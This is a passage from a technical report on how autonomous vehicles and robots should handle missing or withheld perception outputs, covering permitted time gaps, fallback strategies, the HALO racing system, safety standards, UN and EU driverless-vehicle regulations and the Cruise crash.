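| Rain shortens the range | 15 | 6 | 30 | 0.45 | 4 |
| Rain makes the road slippery | 15 | 4 | 40 | 0.49 | 4 |
| Rain does both | 15 | 4 | 30 | None | None |
| Rain does both, slower | 11 | 4 | 30 | 1.05 | 10 |

In the second-to-last row, the robot cannot stop in time even if the detector works perfectly. Slowing to 11 metres per second restores nearly all of the permitted gap. The specification should therefore give the limit as a function of speed and weather, especially since a detector is likely to abstain more often in rain, when the permitted gap is shortest.

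Even the limit of 11 frames is too high for the dry road. If the obstacle comes into range just after the camera has taken an image, the robot loses up to 0.1 seconds before the first missing frame. If the detector also takes 0.1 seconds to process each image, and the tracker needs three detections to confirm an object, the limit falls to seven frames. A moving obstacle leaves even less time. If a cyclist is riding towards the robot at 5 metres per second, the original gap of 1.1 seconds shrinks to 0.14 seconds, before allowing for processing or confirmation.

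ISO 26262, the main standard on electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, defines a closely related quantity, the *fault tolerant time interval*, as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) divides the time needed to handle a fault into detection time and reaction time. For the robot, detection time is the silence before the planner orders braking, and reaction time is the 0.3 seconds before the brakes act.

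The standard leaves the calculation largely to engineers. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) says the standard gives very little guidance on finding and dividing the interval. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), engineers still decide subjectively when the hazardous event begins. In this example, after 1.4 seconds without braking, the robot can no longer avoid the obstacle, but it does not hit it until 2.7 seconds. A team that measured the interval to the impact would allow almost twice as long, and the robot would crash.

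A limit on consecutive misses is also not enough. It would allow seven missing frames, one good frame and seven more missing frames, and a tracker that needs three detections in five frames would never confirm the obstacle. The specification also needs a limit on the total number of misses in a longer window, like the limit described earlier for late answers.

### Choosing what happens during the gap

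| Fallback | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | The scene has hardly changed | Objects move, and new ones are absent |
| Predict | Objects keep moving as before | Somebody brakes, turns or steps out |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The backup still works and can take over in time | One cause disables both, or control switches back and forth |
| Reduce speed or function | Going slower is safe here | The silence lasts too long, or a vehicle behind does not slow down |
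| Stop | The vehicle can stop safely here without the missing output | It stops on a railway crossing or blocks an ambulance |

As with late answers, neither holding the last value nor predicting can reveal a pedestrian who appeared while outputs were missing. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) finds that prediction errors also grow with the time between updates. If a cyclist brakes at 3 m/s² when the outputs stop, a prediction that assumes constant speed is wrong by 1.8 metres after 1.1 seconds.

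If the robot starts to slow at a gentle 2 m/s² after 0.3 seconds without an output, and the brakes again take 0.3 seconds to act, the permitted gap grows from 1.1 to about 1.6 seconds. Slowing down also helps with unknown objects. The National Academies recommend combining caution with better sensing. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and move closer, and at night it could turn up its headlights.

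A simpler backup controller might use radar and a short list of braking rules that engineers can check completely. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, expects many systems to need a rule-based layer that keeps a learned component within safe limits. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes monitors, built from formal specifications, that can trigger a safe state and keep an audit log. But an empty list of detections doesn't violate rules about permitted values, so the backup needs independent evidence, such as a radar echo, to catch a pedestrian the learned component missed.

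The software that chooses between the two controllers can also fail. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires this software to meet ASIL D, the strictest safety level in ISO 26262, and to complete every switch within the fault tolerant time interval.

A system may switch rapidly between the main component and its backup when the main component's results hover around the threshold. If the main planner wants to steer around an obstacle and the backup wants to brake in its lane, a vehicle that alternates between them may do neither properly. A common remedy is to switch to the backup at once but return to the main component only after it has produced a run of good results.

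A shared cause of failure can remove most of the benefit of a backup. Suppose each controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, both fail in one hour in a million. If a tenth of the main controller's failures come from something that also disables the backup, such as a power fault or heavy spray, both fail in about one hour in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

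### A racing car with timeouts

*HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes a safety system for a driverless car in the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a racing competition for university teams. The car can reach 175 mph. It normally estimates its position 100 times a second by combining satellite positioning with motion sensors and wheel speed. If this estimate becomes too uncertain, the system switches to the satellite position alone, which arrives only 20 times a second, and the car slows down to allow for the less frequent updates. If no position is available, the car makes a controlled stop without locking its brakes, because locking them could make it spin.

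HALO has a separate time limit for each missing input. The distances below are for a typical racing speed of 40 metres per second.

| Missing input | Time limit | Distance travelled | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | 0.5 s | 20 m | Controlled stop |
| Signal from the program that selects the position source | 0.5 s | 20 m | Another program takes over |
| Signal from the team's base station | 10 s | 400 m | Controlled stop |
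| Race flags | 25 s | 1,000 m | Controlled stop |

The team based the first limit on 20 metres, which they considered the furthest the car could safely travel without a new satellite position. But the limit is fixed in seconds, and at 175 mph the car would cover 39 metres in that time. The car then has to stop while still steering without a new satellite position. From 40 metres per second, that takes 80 metres even when braking at 10 m/s². The calculation for a permitted gap should include whatever the fallback needs in order to work.

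The last two limits are long enough for the car to drive through places with poor radio reception. They reflect how long an outage usually lasts, so they do not show that the car can safely miss a red flag for a kilometre. Harder and colleagues accept this partly because the base station can also stop the car.

To avoid rapid switching, HALO requires several good estimates in a row before it returns to the faster source. In the paper's example fault, the uncertainty was 0.12385, barely above the limit of 0.1225, so without this rule a little noise could have made the car switch repeatedly. (The limit is the square of 0.35 metres, although the paper calls it the square root.) After a controlled stop begins, the car ignores requests to speed up until five seconds have passed without a stop signal.

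The position backup is less independent than it looks because it uses the same satellite receivers as the faster estimate. Losing the satellite signal removes the backup and leaves the faster estimate without corrections. HALO has more fallbacks for stopping. If the program that requests a controlled stop crashes, a monitor sets the target speed to zero. If the speed controller has also crashed, the monitor sends a moderate braking command directly. If that route is unavailable too, the last resort is to shut off the engine.

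HALO is weakest on perception, where most of the signals between the lidar and the final list of opponents have no safety monitor. If the lidar data stop, the software tells a person at the base station, who decides whether the car may continue. If the lidar works but the detector misses an opponent, the main protection is an overtaking rule that lets the car return to the inside line only when at least $n$ of the latest $k$ measurements put the opponent a safe distance behind. The rule requires positive evidence of a gap, so one empty list does not permit the move.

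The paper's sample code discards any value that is out of range or too inaccurate, without sending anything on. A timeout will detect the missing output only if its timer restarts when the program *accepts* a value. If the timer restarts whenever a value *arrives*, the program could reject every value for a minute without raising an alarm.

Harder and colleagues had too little track time to test each part rigorously. They present recorded examples of three kinds of fault and acknowledge that the design assumes the monitors work. The examples show that the fallbacks can work, but not how often they would fail.

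### Limits on errors and abstentions together

A detector can meet any limit on wrong answers by abstaining more, and any limit on abstentions by guessing. Suppose a team tests three versions on 1,000 frames that each contain a pedestrian:

| Version | Answered | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 980 | 15 | 1.5% | 2% |
| B | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 40% |
| C | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0% |

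A and B meet a limit of 2% on the error rate, and B looks best if that is the only requirement. A and C meet a limit of 5% on the abstention rate, so only A meets both limits. But A's 20 abstentions could be consecutive and last two seconds, so the limit on the gap is still necessary. All three limits should apply separately at night, in rain and in other important conditions.

The error limit can come from a target for the whole vehicle. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) derives a permitted rate of perception errors from an acceptable rate of vehicle failures and the probability of a dangerous traffic situation. If designers accept one failure in 100,000 hours and a severe miss would be dangerous 2% of the time, the detector may have one such miss every 2,000 hours. The calculation assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than in others. Fog would break this assumption because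 it hides pedestrians and leaves less time to brake. The paper acknowledges a similar problem with its assumption that misses do not depend on speed.

The permitted gap depends on the vehicle and the road, so it stays the same when a team retrains its model. Salay and colleagues used this to design a safety case in which the team has to measure the miss rates again after retraining but can keep most of the argument.

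### Evidence that the fallback works

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing faults to see how a system responds. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) connected Apollo, an open-source driving system, to a simulator and replaced its perception with a program given every object's position. The program removed objects from its output for periods of different lengths. They ran each experiment at least 30 times, including one scenario in which the car followed another vehicle to a red light.

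Detecting the other vehicle more often prevented more collisions until the detection rate reached about 75%, after which further increases made no difference. The length of the longest gap between detections mattered much more, and the car could often avoid a collision with a low detection rate if each gap was short. This supports specifying a maximum gap as well as a minimum average detection rate.

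A second scenario shows that Apollo needs an object's history as well as a detection in every frame. The program always reported a pedestrian crossing the road, but it sometimes dropped the person's history and presented them as a new object. When this happened about half the time, Apollo could not estimate the person's speed and did not brake, much like the Uber car in Tempe. In another test, with a pedestrian standing in the road, Apollo failed even when its perception data were perfect. Engineers should therefore run each scenario without a fault first, or they may blame the detector for the planner's mistake.

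For the robot on a dry road, a test program could remove runs of six, seven and eight frames, starting at different moments, and check that the robot stops in time after six or seven. It should also send each status value, alternate good and missing frames, and disable the main component and its backup at the same time. These tests show how the robot reacts to missing output, but not how often that will happen.

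Engineers can extend the log of deleted boxes described earlier to every withheld answer, recording the vehicle's speed, how long the component gave no answer and the fallback used. Reviewers can then label a random sample to estimate how many of the withheld answers were right and how many concerned someone in the vehicle's path. Engineers can also compare the longest periods without an answer with the limit for the vehicle's speed. But the log will not contain pedestrians the model never detected, so reviewers also need a sample of ordinary driving.

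Some evidence comes only from use on the road. Developers can test a novelty filter only on unusual objects they have thought of, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check before deployment whether these resemble the ones the system will encounter. If the abstention rate doubles after a city changes its street lighting, the team should review the threshold and the fallback, even if there has been no accident.

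### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) states that the standard does not address a system's nominal performance, meaning how well it works when nothing is broken. The standard clearly covers a detector that stops producing output because its processor has crashed, but it is hard to treat a detector as malfunctioning when it abstains in low sun as designed. Part 10 also has guidance for functions whose loss would be dangerous, and a team could apply that guidance to a detector that abstains.

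ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that fall short without a fault, such as a camera dazzled by the sun. The robot has the same 1.1 seconds whether the component crashes or abstains, but a team that analyses crashes under one standard and abstentions under the other could end up with a time limit for only one of them. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

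**ISO/PAS 8800**, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is more specific. It covers risks from inadequate AI outputs as well as from faults. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 derives requirements from several sources, including safety analyses and shortcomings found in operation. An August 2024 ISO draft has sections on managing uncertainty, designing thresholds, redundancy and collecting field data. No heading mentions abstention, but a limit on withheld answers would fit under several.

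*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that nobody has yet turned the acceptable risk for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions into error rates for their components, a step that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes has already been done. Calculations like the one for the robot supply part of what is missing. ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision since February 2026.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case. A team could claim in its safety case that its robot never drives at 15 metres per second for more than seven frames without a usable result. The team would then have to justify that limit and show that the robot keeps to it.

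The University of York's AMLAS method builds a safety argument for a single learned component. Its SACE method builds one for a whole autonomous system and covers what happens when the system leaves its intended conditions. AMLAS divides a component's safety requirements into performance and robustness, so a team has to add its own limit on abstention. Salay and colleagues criticise earlier work in the same tradition for giving no details of how to turn a vehicle requirement into a component requirement.

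Specifying a fallback is harder for language models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles, and identifies late answers as one of the two most pressing problems. Until the standards fill these gaps, a team can apply the same method by giving refusals their own status value, setting a time limit and specifying what the car does when it gets no answer.

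## What driving regulations require when a vehicle cannot continue

A limit on missing outputs protects people only if the vehicle responds safely when it reaches the limit. Regulators have specified part of this response for vehicles on public roads, and the last resort is nearly always to stop.

### The vocabulary of fallback

Regulators take many of their terms from J3016, SAE International's engineering standard. One of these terms, the *dynamic driving task*, covers everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes steering, controlling speed, detecting and responding to objects, planning manoeuvres and signalling in the task, but not choosing a destination. Because detection is part of the task, a car without usable detections can't perform all of it, even if its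 steering and brakes work.

In J3016, *fallback* is the response when a failure affects the system's driving or the vehicle leaves its *operational design domain* (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for). Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*. The previous section used "fallback" more broadly, to include responses as brief as reusing the last result. Robotaxis have no *fallback-ready user* ("fallback user" in the UN rules), a person who may look away from the road but has to take over when the system signals.

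In January 2020, the British Standards Institution defined the end state as one that minimises the likelihood of a collision. By June, it had changed this to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash (BSI, *Minimal risk condition*, 2020). The new definition added the stop and dropped the claim that the risk is as low as possible. UN drafters later replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a test table, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows UN vehicle rules. "Mitigated" is more accurate, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is seldom as safe as it could be.

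### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions. It came into force in January 2021, according to the treaty record of the United Nations (2020). It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. When a failure affects the system's ability to meet the regulation, the sequence is:

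1. The system asks the driver to take over as soon as it detects the failure.
2. It keeps driving. It may slow down, but normally it may not stop yet.
3. After four seconds at most, it makes the warning stronger, for example by shaking the seat.
4. If the driver still does not respond, it starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, no earlier than ten seconds after the first request, and turns on the hazard lights.
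5. It brakes to a standstill, aiming for no more than 4 m/s², in the safest stopping area it can reach or otherwise in its lane.
6. It switches itself off, and the car does not move again until a person drives it.

At 130 km/h, a car that keeps its speed for ten seconds travels 361 metres, then needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². The robot vehicle in the previous section could go only about one second without detections. Regulation 157 lists the loss of a single sensor and the loss of data needed to calculate the car's path as examples of ordinary failures. Either can leave the planner without an output. The car therefore needs a second source of detections to drive safely until the driver takes over.

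If the failure is severe, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately. The manufacturer declares which failures will trigger this immediate start, but the loss of a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. A team that uses one camera for a vital detection can't rely on this exception to make up for having no backup.

Regulation 157 has a sensible rule for one kind of empty result. Before changing lanes, a system that detects no vehicle approaching from behind must still assume that there is one at the limit of its sensors' range. In an ordinary lane change, it must assume that this vehicle is travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The rule does not account for vehicles that the system fails to detect within that range, so it would not protect a motorcyclist whom the detector missed 20 metres behind the car.

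### The global rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules are meant to provide common safety requirements and a shared method of checking them. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for members of the 1958 Agreement, who recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for members of the 1998 Agreement, including the United States.

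Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of it on 30 July 2026, giving them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object by 30 January 2027, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at once. The global technical regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of such a text into its own rules, and must give the forum its reasons if it can't.

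A British working paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, discusses five reasons for a vehicle to reach a mitigated risk condition: a collision, a fault, a remote command that disables automated driving, an exit from the operational design domain, and a fallback user who fails to take over.

The rules distinguish features that can rely on a fallback user (ADSF-1) from those that do not (ADSF-2). An SAE proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) corrects draft guidance that had allowed ADSF-2 features to meet a lower standard. After leaving their operational design domain, both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location that traffic rules permit. Other differences are unsettled, and according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), experts recommended in April 2026 that an explanation of how each kind falls back be dropped because the drafting group had not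 fully explored the question.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed an explicit rule for cases where the fallback user is not ready to take over in the time allowed. The system would have to cancel the handover and fall back to a mitigated risk condition. They also want the system to skip the handover if there is too little time for one. GlobalAutoRegs dates these proposals to September and October 2026. They suggest that the adopted text is less clear on this point than Regulation 157, which specifies ten seconds.

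Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a vehicle in a mitigated risk condition should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, with hazard lights as a possible addition. Amendments from May 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), set the deceleration in a test table at 4 m/s², as in Regulation 157. They also require the vehicle's event data to include camera images from seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after.

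Manufacturers also have to describe how each feature responds to failures. The options in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) include redundancy, a mix of different systems and the removal of some automated functions. The description is a natural place to record how long each output may be missing and which fallback follows.

The rules also prohibit unreasonable disruption to traffic. The United Kingdom revised its guidance in April 2026 to clarify that ordinary driving does not break this rule, even when others have to adjust their speed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) lists as examples joining a motorway from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. These examples do not establish how long a car may wait for a remote agent's answer before the delay becomes unreasonable.

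### What the rules leave open

The global rules set out when a vehicle has to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The draft guidance, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, lists four possible outcomes: stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking spot.

The right choice depends on which output is missing. A car that has lost a rear sensor might be able to drive safely to a car park. If the nearest one is 2 kilometres away and the car travels at 15 metres per second, it will need more than two minutes of usable results from its remaining sensors. A car with no view of the road ahead should stop much sooner, even if it has to stop in its lane.

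This flexibility makes failures harder to count. Manufacturers must report each case in which a vehicle needs to reach a mitigated risk condition but fails to. In April 2026, SAE pointed out that the text does not require a report when the vehicle stops in an unsafe location, a term the regulation does not define. It also does not require one when conflicts occur during the fallback but the vehicle still reaches the mitigated risk condition. Under SAE's reading, set out in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a fleet could stop repeatedly on railway crossings and still report no failed fallbacks. Other reporting duties might reveal the problem, especially after a crash.

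The drafters deliberately made the rules flexible. In a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the drafting group's Japanese co-chair explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. This is reasonable, because one stopping procedure would be wrong for vehicles as different as a city taxi and a motorway lorry. But it makes safety depend much more on the safety case, and an approval authority needs enough expertise to notice when the manufacturer has assumed there that every stop is safe.

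The guidance was still a draft in spring 2026, with a revision due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The next round of work may fill some of the gaps. In October, the United Kingdom suggested possible new requirements for when expected remote support does not reach a vehicle, as happened in the San Francisco blackout. According to another British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them.

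### The European rules

The European Union has had rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. They cover automated parking and vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route. The table compares these rules with the UN rules.

| | UN Regulation 157 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Global rules of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who responds first | The driver | The system | A fallback user or the system |
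| When the stop begins | At least 10 seconds after an unanswered request, or at once after a severe failure | On reaching the edge of the operational design domain, or when a failure prevents driving | Depends on the feature and the situation |
| Where the vehicle stops | The safest area it can reach, otherwise its lane | The safest possible place | A safe location, which the rules do not define |
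| When it may move again | When a person drives it | When checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone | Duties after the stop are still under discussion |

The European Commission also requires the longest list of records. The vehicle must log each request to a remote operator, each minimal risk manoeuvre, each minimal risk condition reached and each failure, with the reason, place and time. But the time need only be accurate to within one second. If a vehicle can safely go 1.1 seconds without detections, an investigator could not tell from such a log whether it responded in time.

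In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The rules are meant to allow these cars in unlimited numbers instead of 1,500 registrations per type each year. To avoid needless stops, a car that only seems to have left its permitted area because of a brief positioning error may continue once it has confirmed where it is. The manufacturer must still make sure that the car is safe until then.

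Three of the parking tests concern missing outputs. In one, testers cover a sensor that monitors the car's path, and in another, they cut a sensor's data connection. The car should be able to detect both losses. The third test checks directly for silent omissions. Testers place objects in the car's path that are hard to detect, for instance because they have a uniform surface or barely stand out from the background.

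Other tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the European Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object. If a system can't detect a crawling toddler, the manufacturer could specify a larger child and the system could pass. Approval authorities can ask for additional scenarios, and should wherever small children may be present.

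### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

In its recall notice to NHTSA the next month, Cruise said the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. This triggered the fallback Cruise had designed for such collisions, which was to pull out of traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera still had the legs of the woman under the car in view. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track her after the impact, so the fallback did not account for her.

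The car was right to stop the first time, and the harm came from its attempt to find a better place. In other situations moving is the right response, because a car that stays in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Suppose that dragging a person counts as 1,000 units of harm and staying in a city lane counts as 10. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below 1%. If staying in the lane counts as 200, as it might on a fast road at night, the limit is 20%. An empty list of detections is poor evidence that the chance is below either limit, especially just after an impact, because the car's body can block the sensors' view of someone on the ground beside it.

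The European Commission's rules would not clearly have prevented the car's second movement in San Francisco. After an accident, they require the system to aim to stop the vehicle and to aim to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which, read literally, matches the order of events there. A careful manufacturer could argue that the safest possible place after hitting someone is where the car has already stopped, but the rule on accidents does not explicitly require the system to check for people under the vehicle before the manoeuvre. The valet-parking rules are better on this point because they require a direct transfer to the minimal risk condition after "recognised damage", although a collision with a pedestrian may leave no damage that the car can recognise.

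Regulation 157 lets a car drive off by itself after an emergency stop, once the risk of collision has gone. The car has to wait for a person only after a minimum risk manoeuvre. However, the regulation usefully requires the system to respond to any collision that a competent and careful human driver would be expected to recognise, even if its own software does not. A driver who had just seen a woman fall in front of the car would not have assumed that the impact was at the side.

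Under SAE's reading of the global rules, the dragging incident would not have counted as a failed fallback, because the taxi eventually stopped. NHTSA may address the problem in new voluntary guidance. The proposed topics include behaviour after a crash, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and comments are open until July 2027.

### From a missed detection to the duty to stop

Suppose a driverless shuttle approved under the EU rules is travelling at night, and a pedestrian in dark clothing steps into the road. The table shows three ways the planner could fail to receive a detection of the pedestrian.

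| | The camera fails | The detector abstains | The detector misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the shuttle registers | A fault | No answer for part of the scene | An empty road |
| Duty to fall back | Yes, if it can no longer perform the driving task | Only if the manufacturer treats the abstention as a failure or as the edge of the operational design domain | None |
| Required record before a crash | The failure, with time and place | None, unless a fallback or a request for remote help follows | None |

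The middle column depends on how the European Commission defines a failure, which is the end of a component's intended behaviour because of a fault. As with ISO 26262, an abstention that works as designed hardly fits this definition. The manufacturer can still make the abstention lead to a stop by including the light level in the operational design domain. It should do this explicitly, because otherwise the component may abstain without the vehicle being required to respond.

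In the last column, the shuttle does not detect a problem, because its self-diagnosis finds the camera and processor working and darkness is within its operational design domain. Nothing therefore triggers a manoeuvre, hazard lights or a call to an operator. Unless an independent sensor detects the pedestrian, the first event that could trigger any of these duties is the collision, and then only if the shuttle detects it.

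The shuttle has still broken a rule. The European Commission requires it to detect and respond to pedestrians, and lists missed detections among the hazards a manufacturer must deal with even when nothing is faulty. But that duty applies to the vehicle's design and testing, so it can't make the shuttle stop for somebody it has not detected.

Checks on the road reveal only some detection failures. Regulation 157 requires continuous self-checks and gives the example of confirming, after each start, that the system has detected at least one object at its full declared range. This is better than waiting for a fault message because it requires positive evidence that the sensors work. But a system that detects a lorry at that distance may still miss a person much closer.

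Monitoring a fleet could reveal dangerous patterns before a crash. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An automated vehicle that calculates such distances from its own detections will have no distance for a pedestrian it fails to detect.

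The images that the global rules require would help investigators more, because a person can see in them what the detector missed. But they cover only the seconds around a recorded event. If the shuttle passes within a metre of the pedestrian without touching them, it may not record an event, and the first report of the missed detection may come from the pedestrian.
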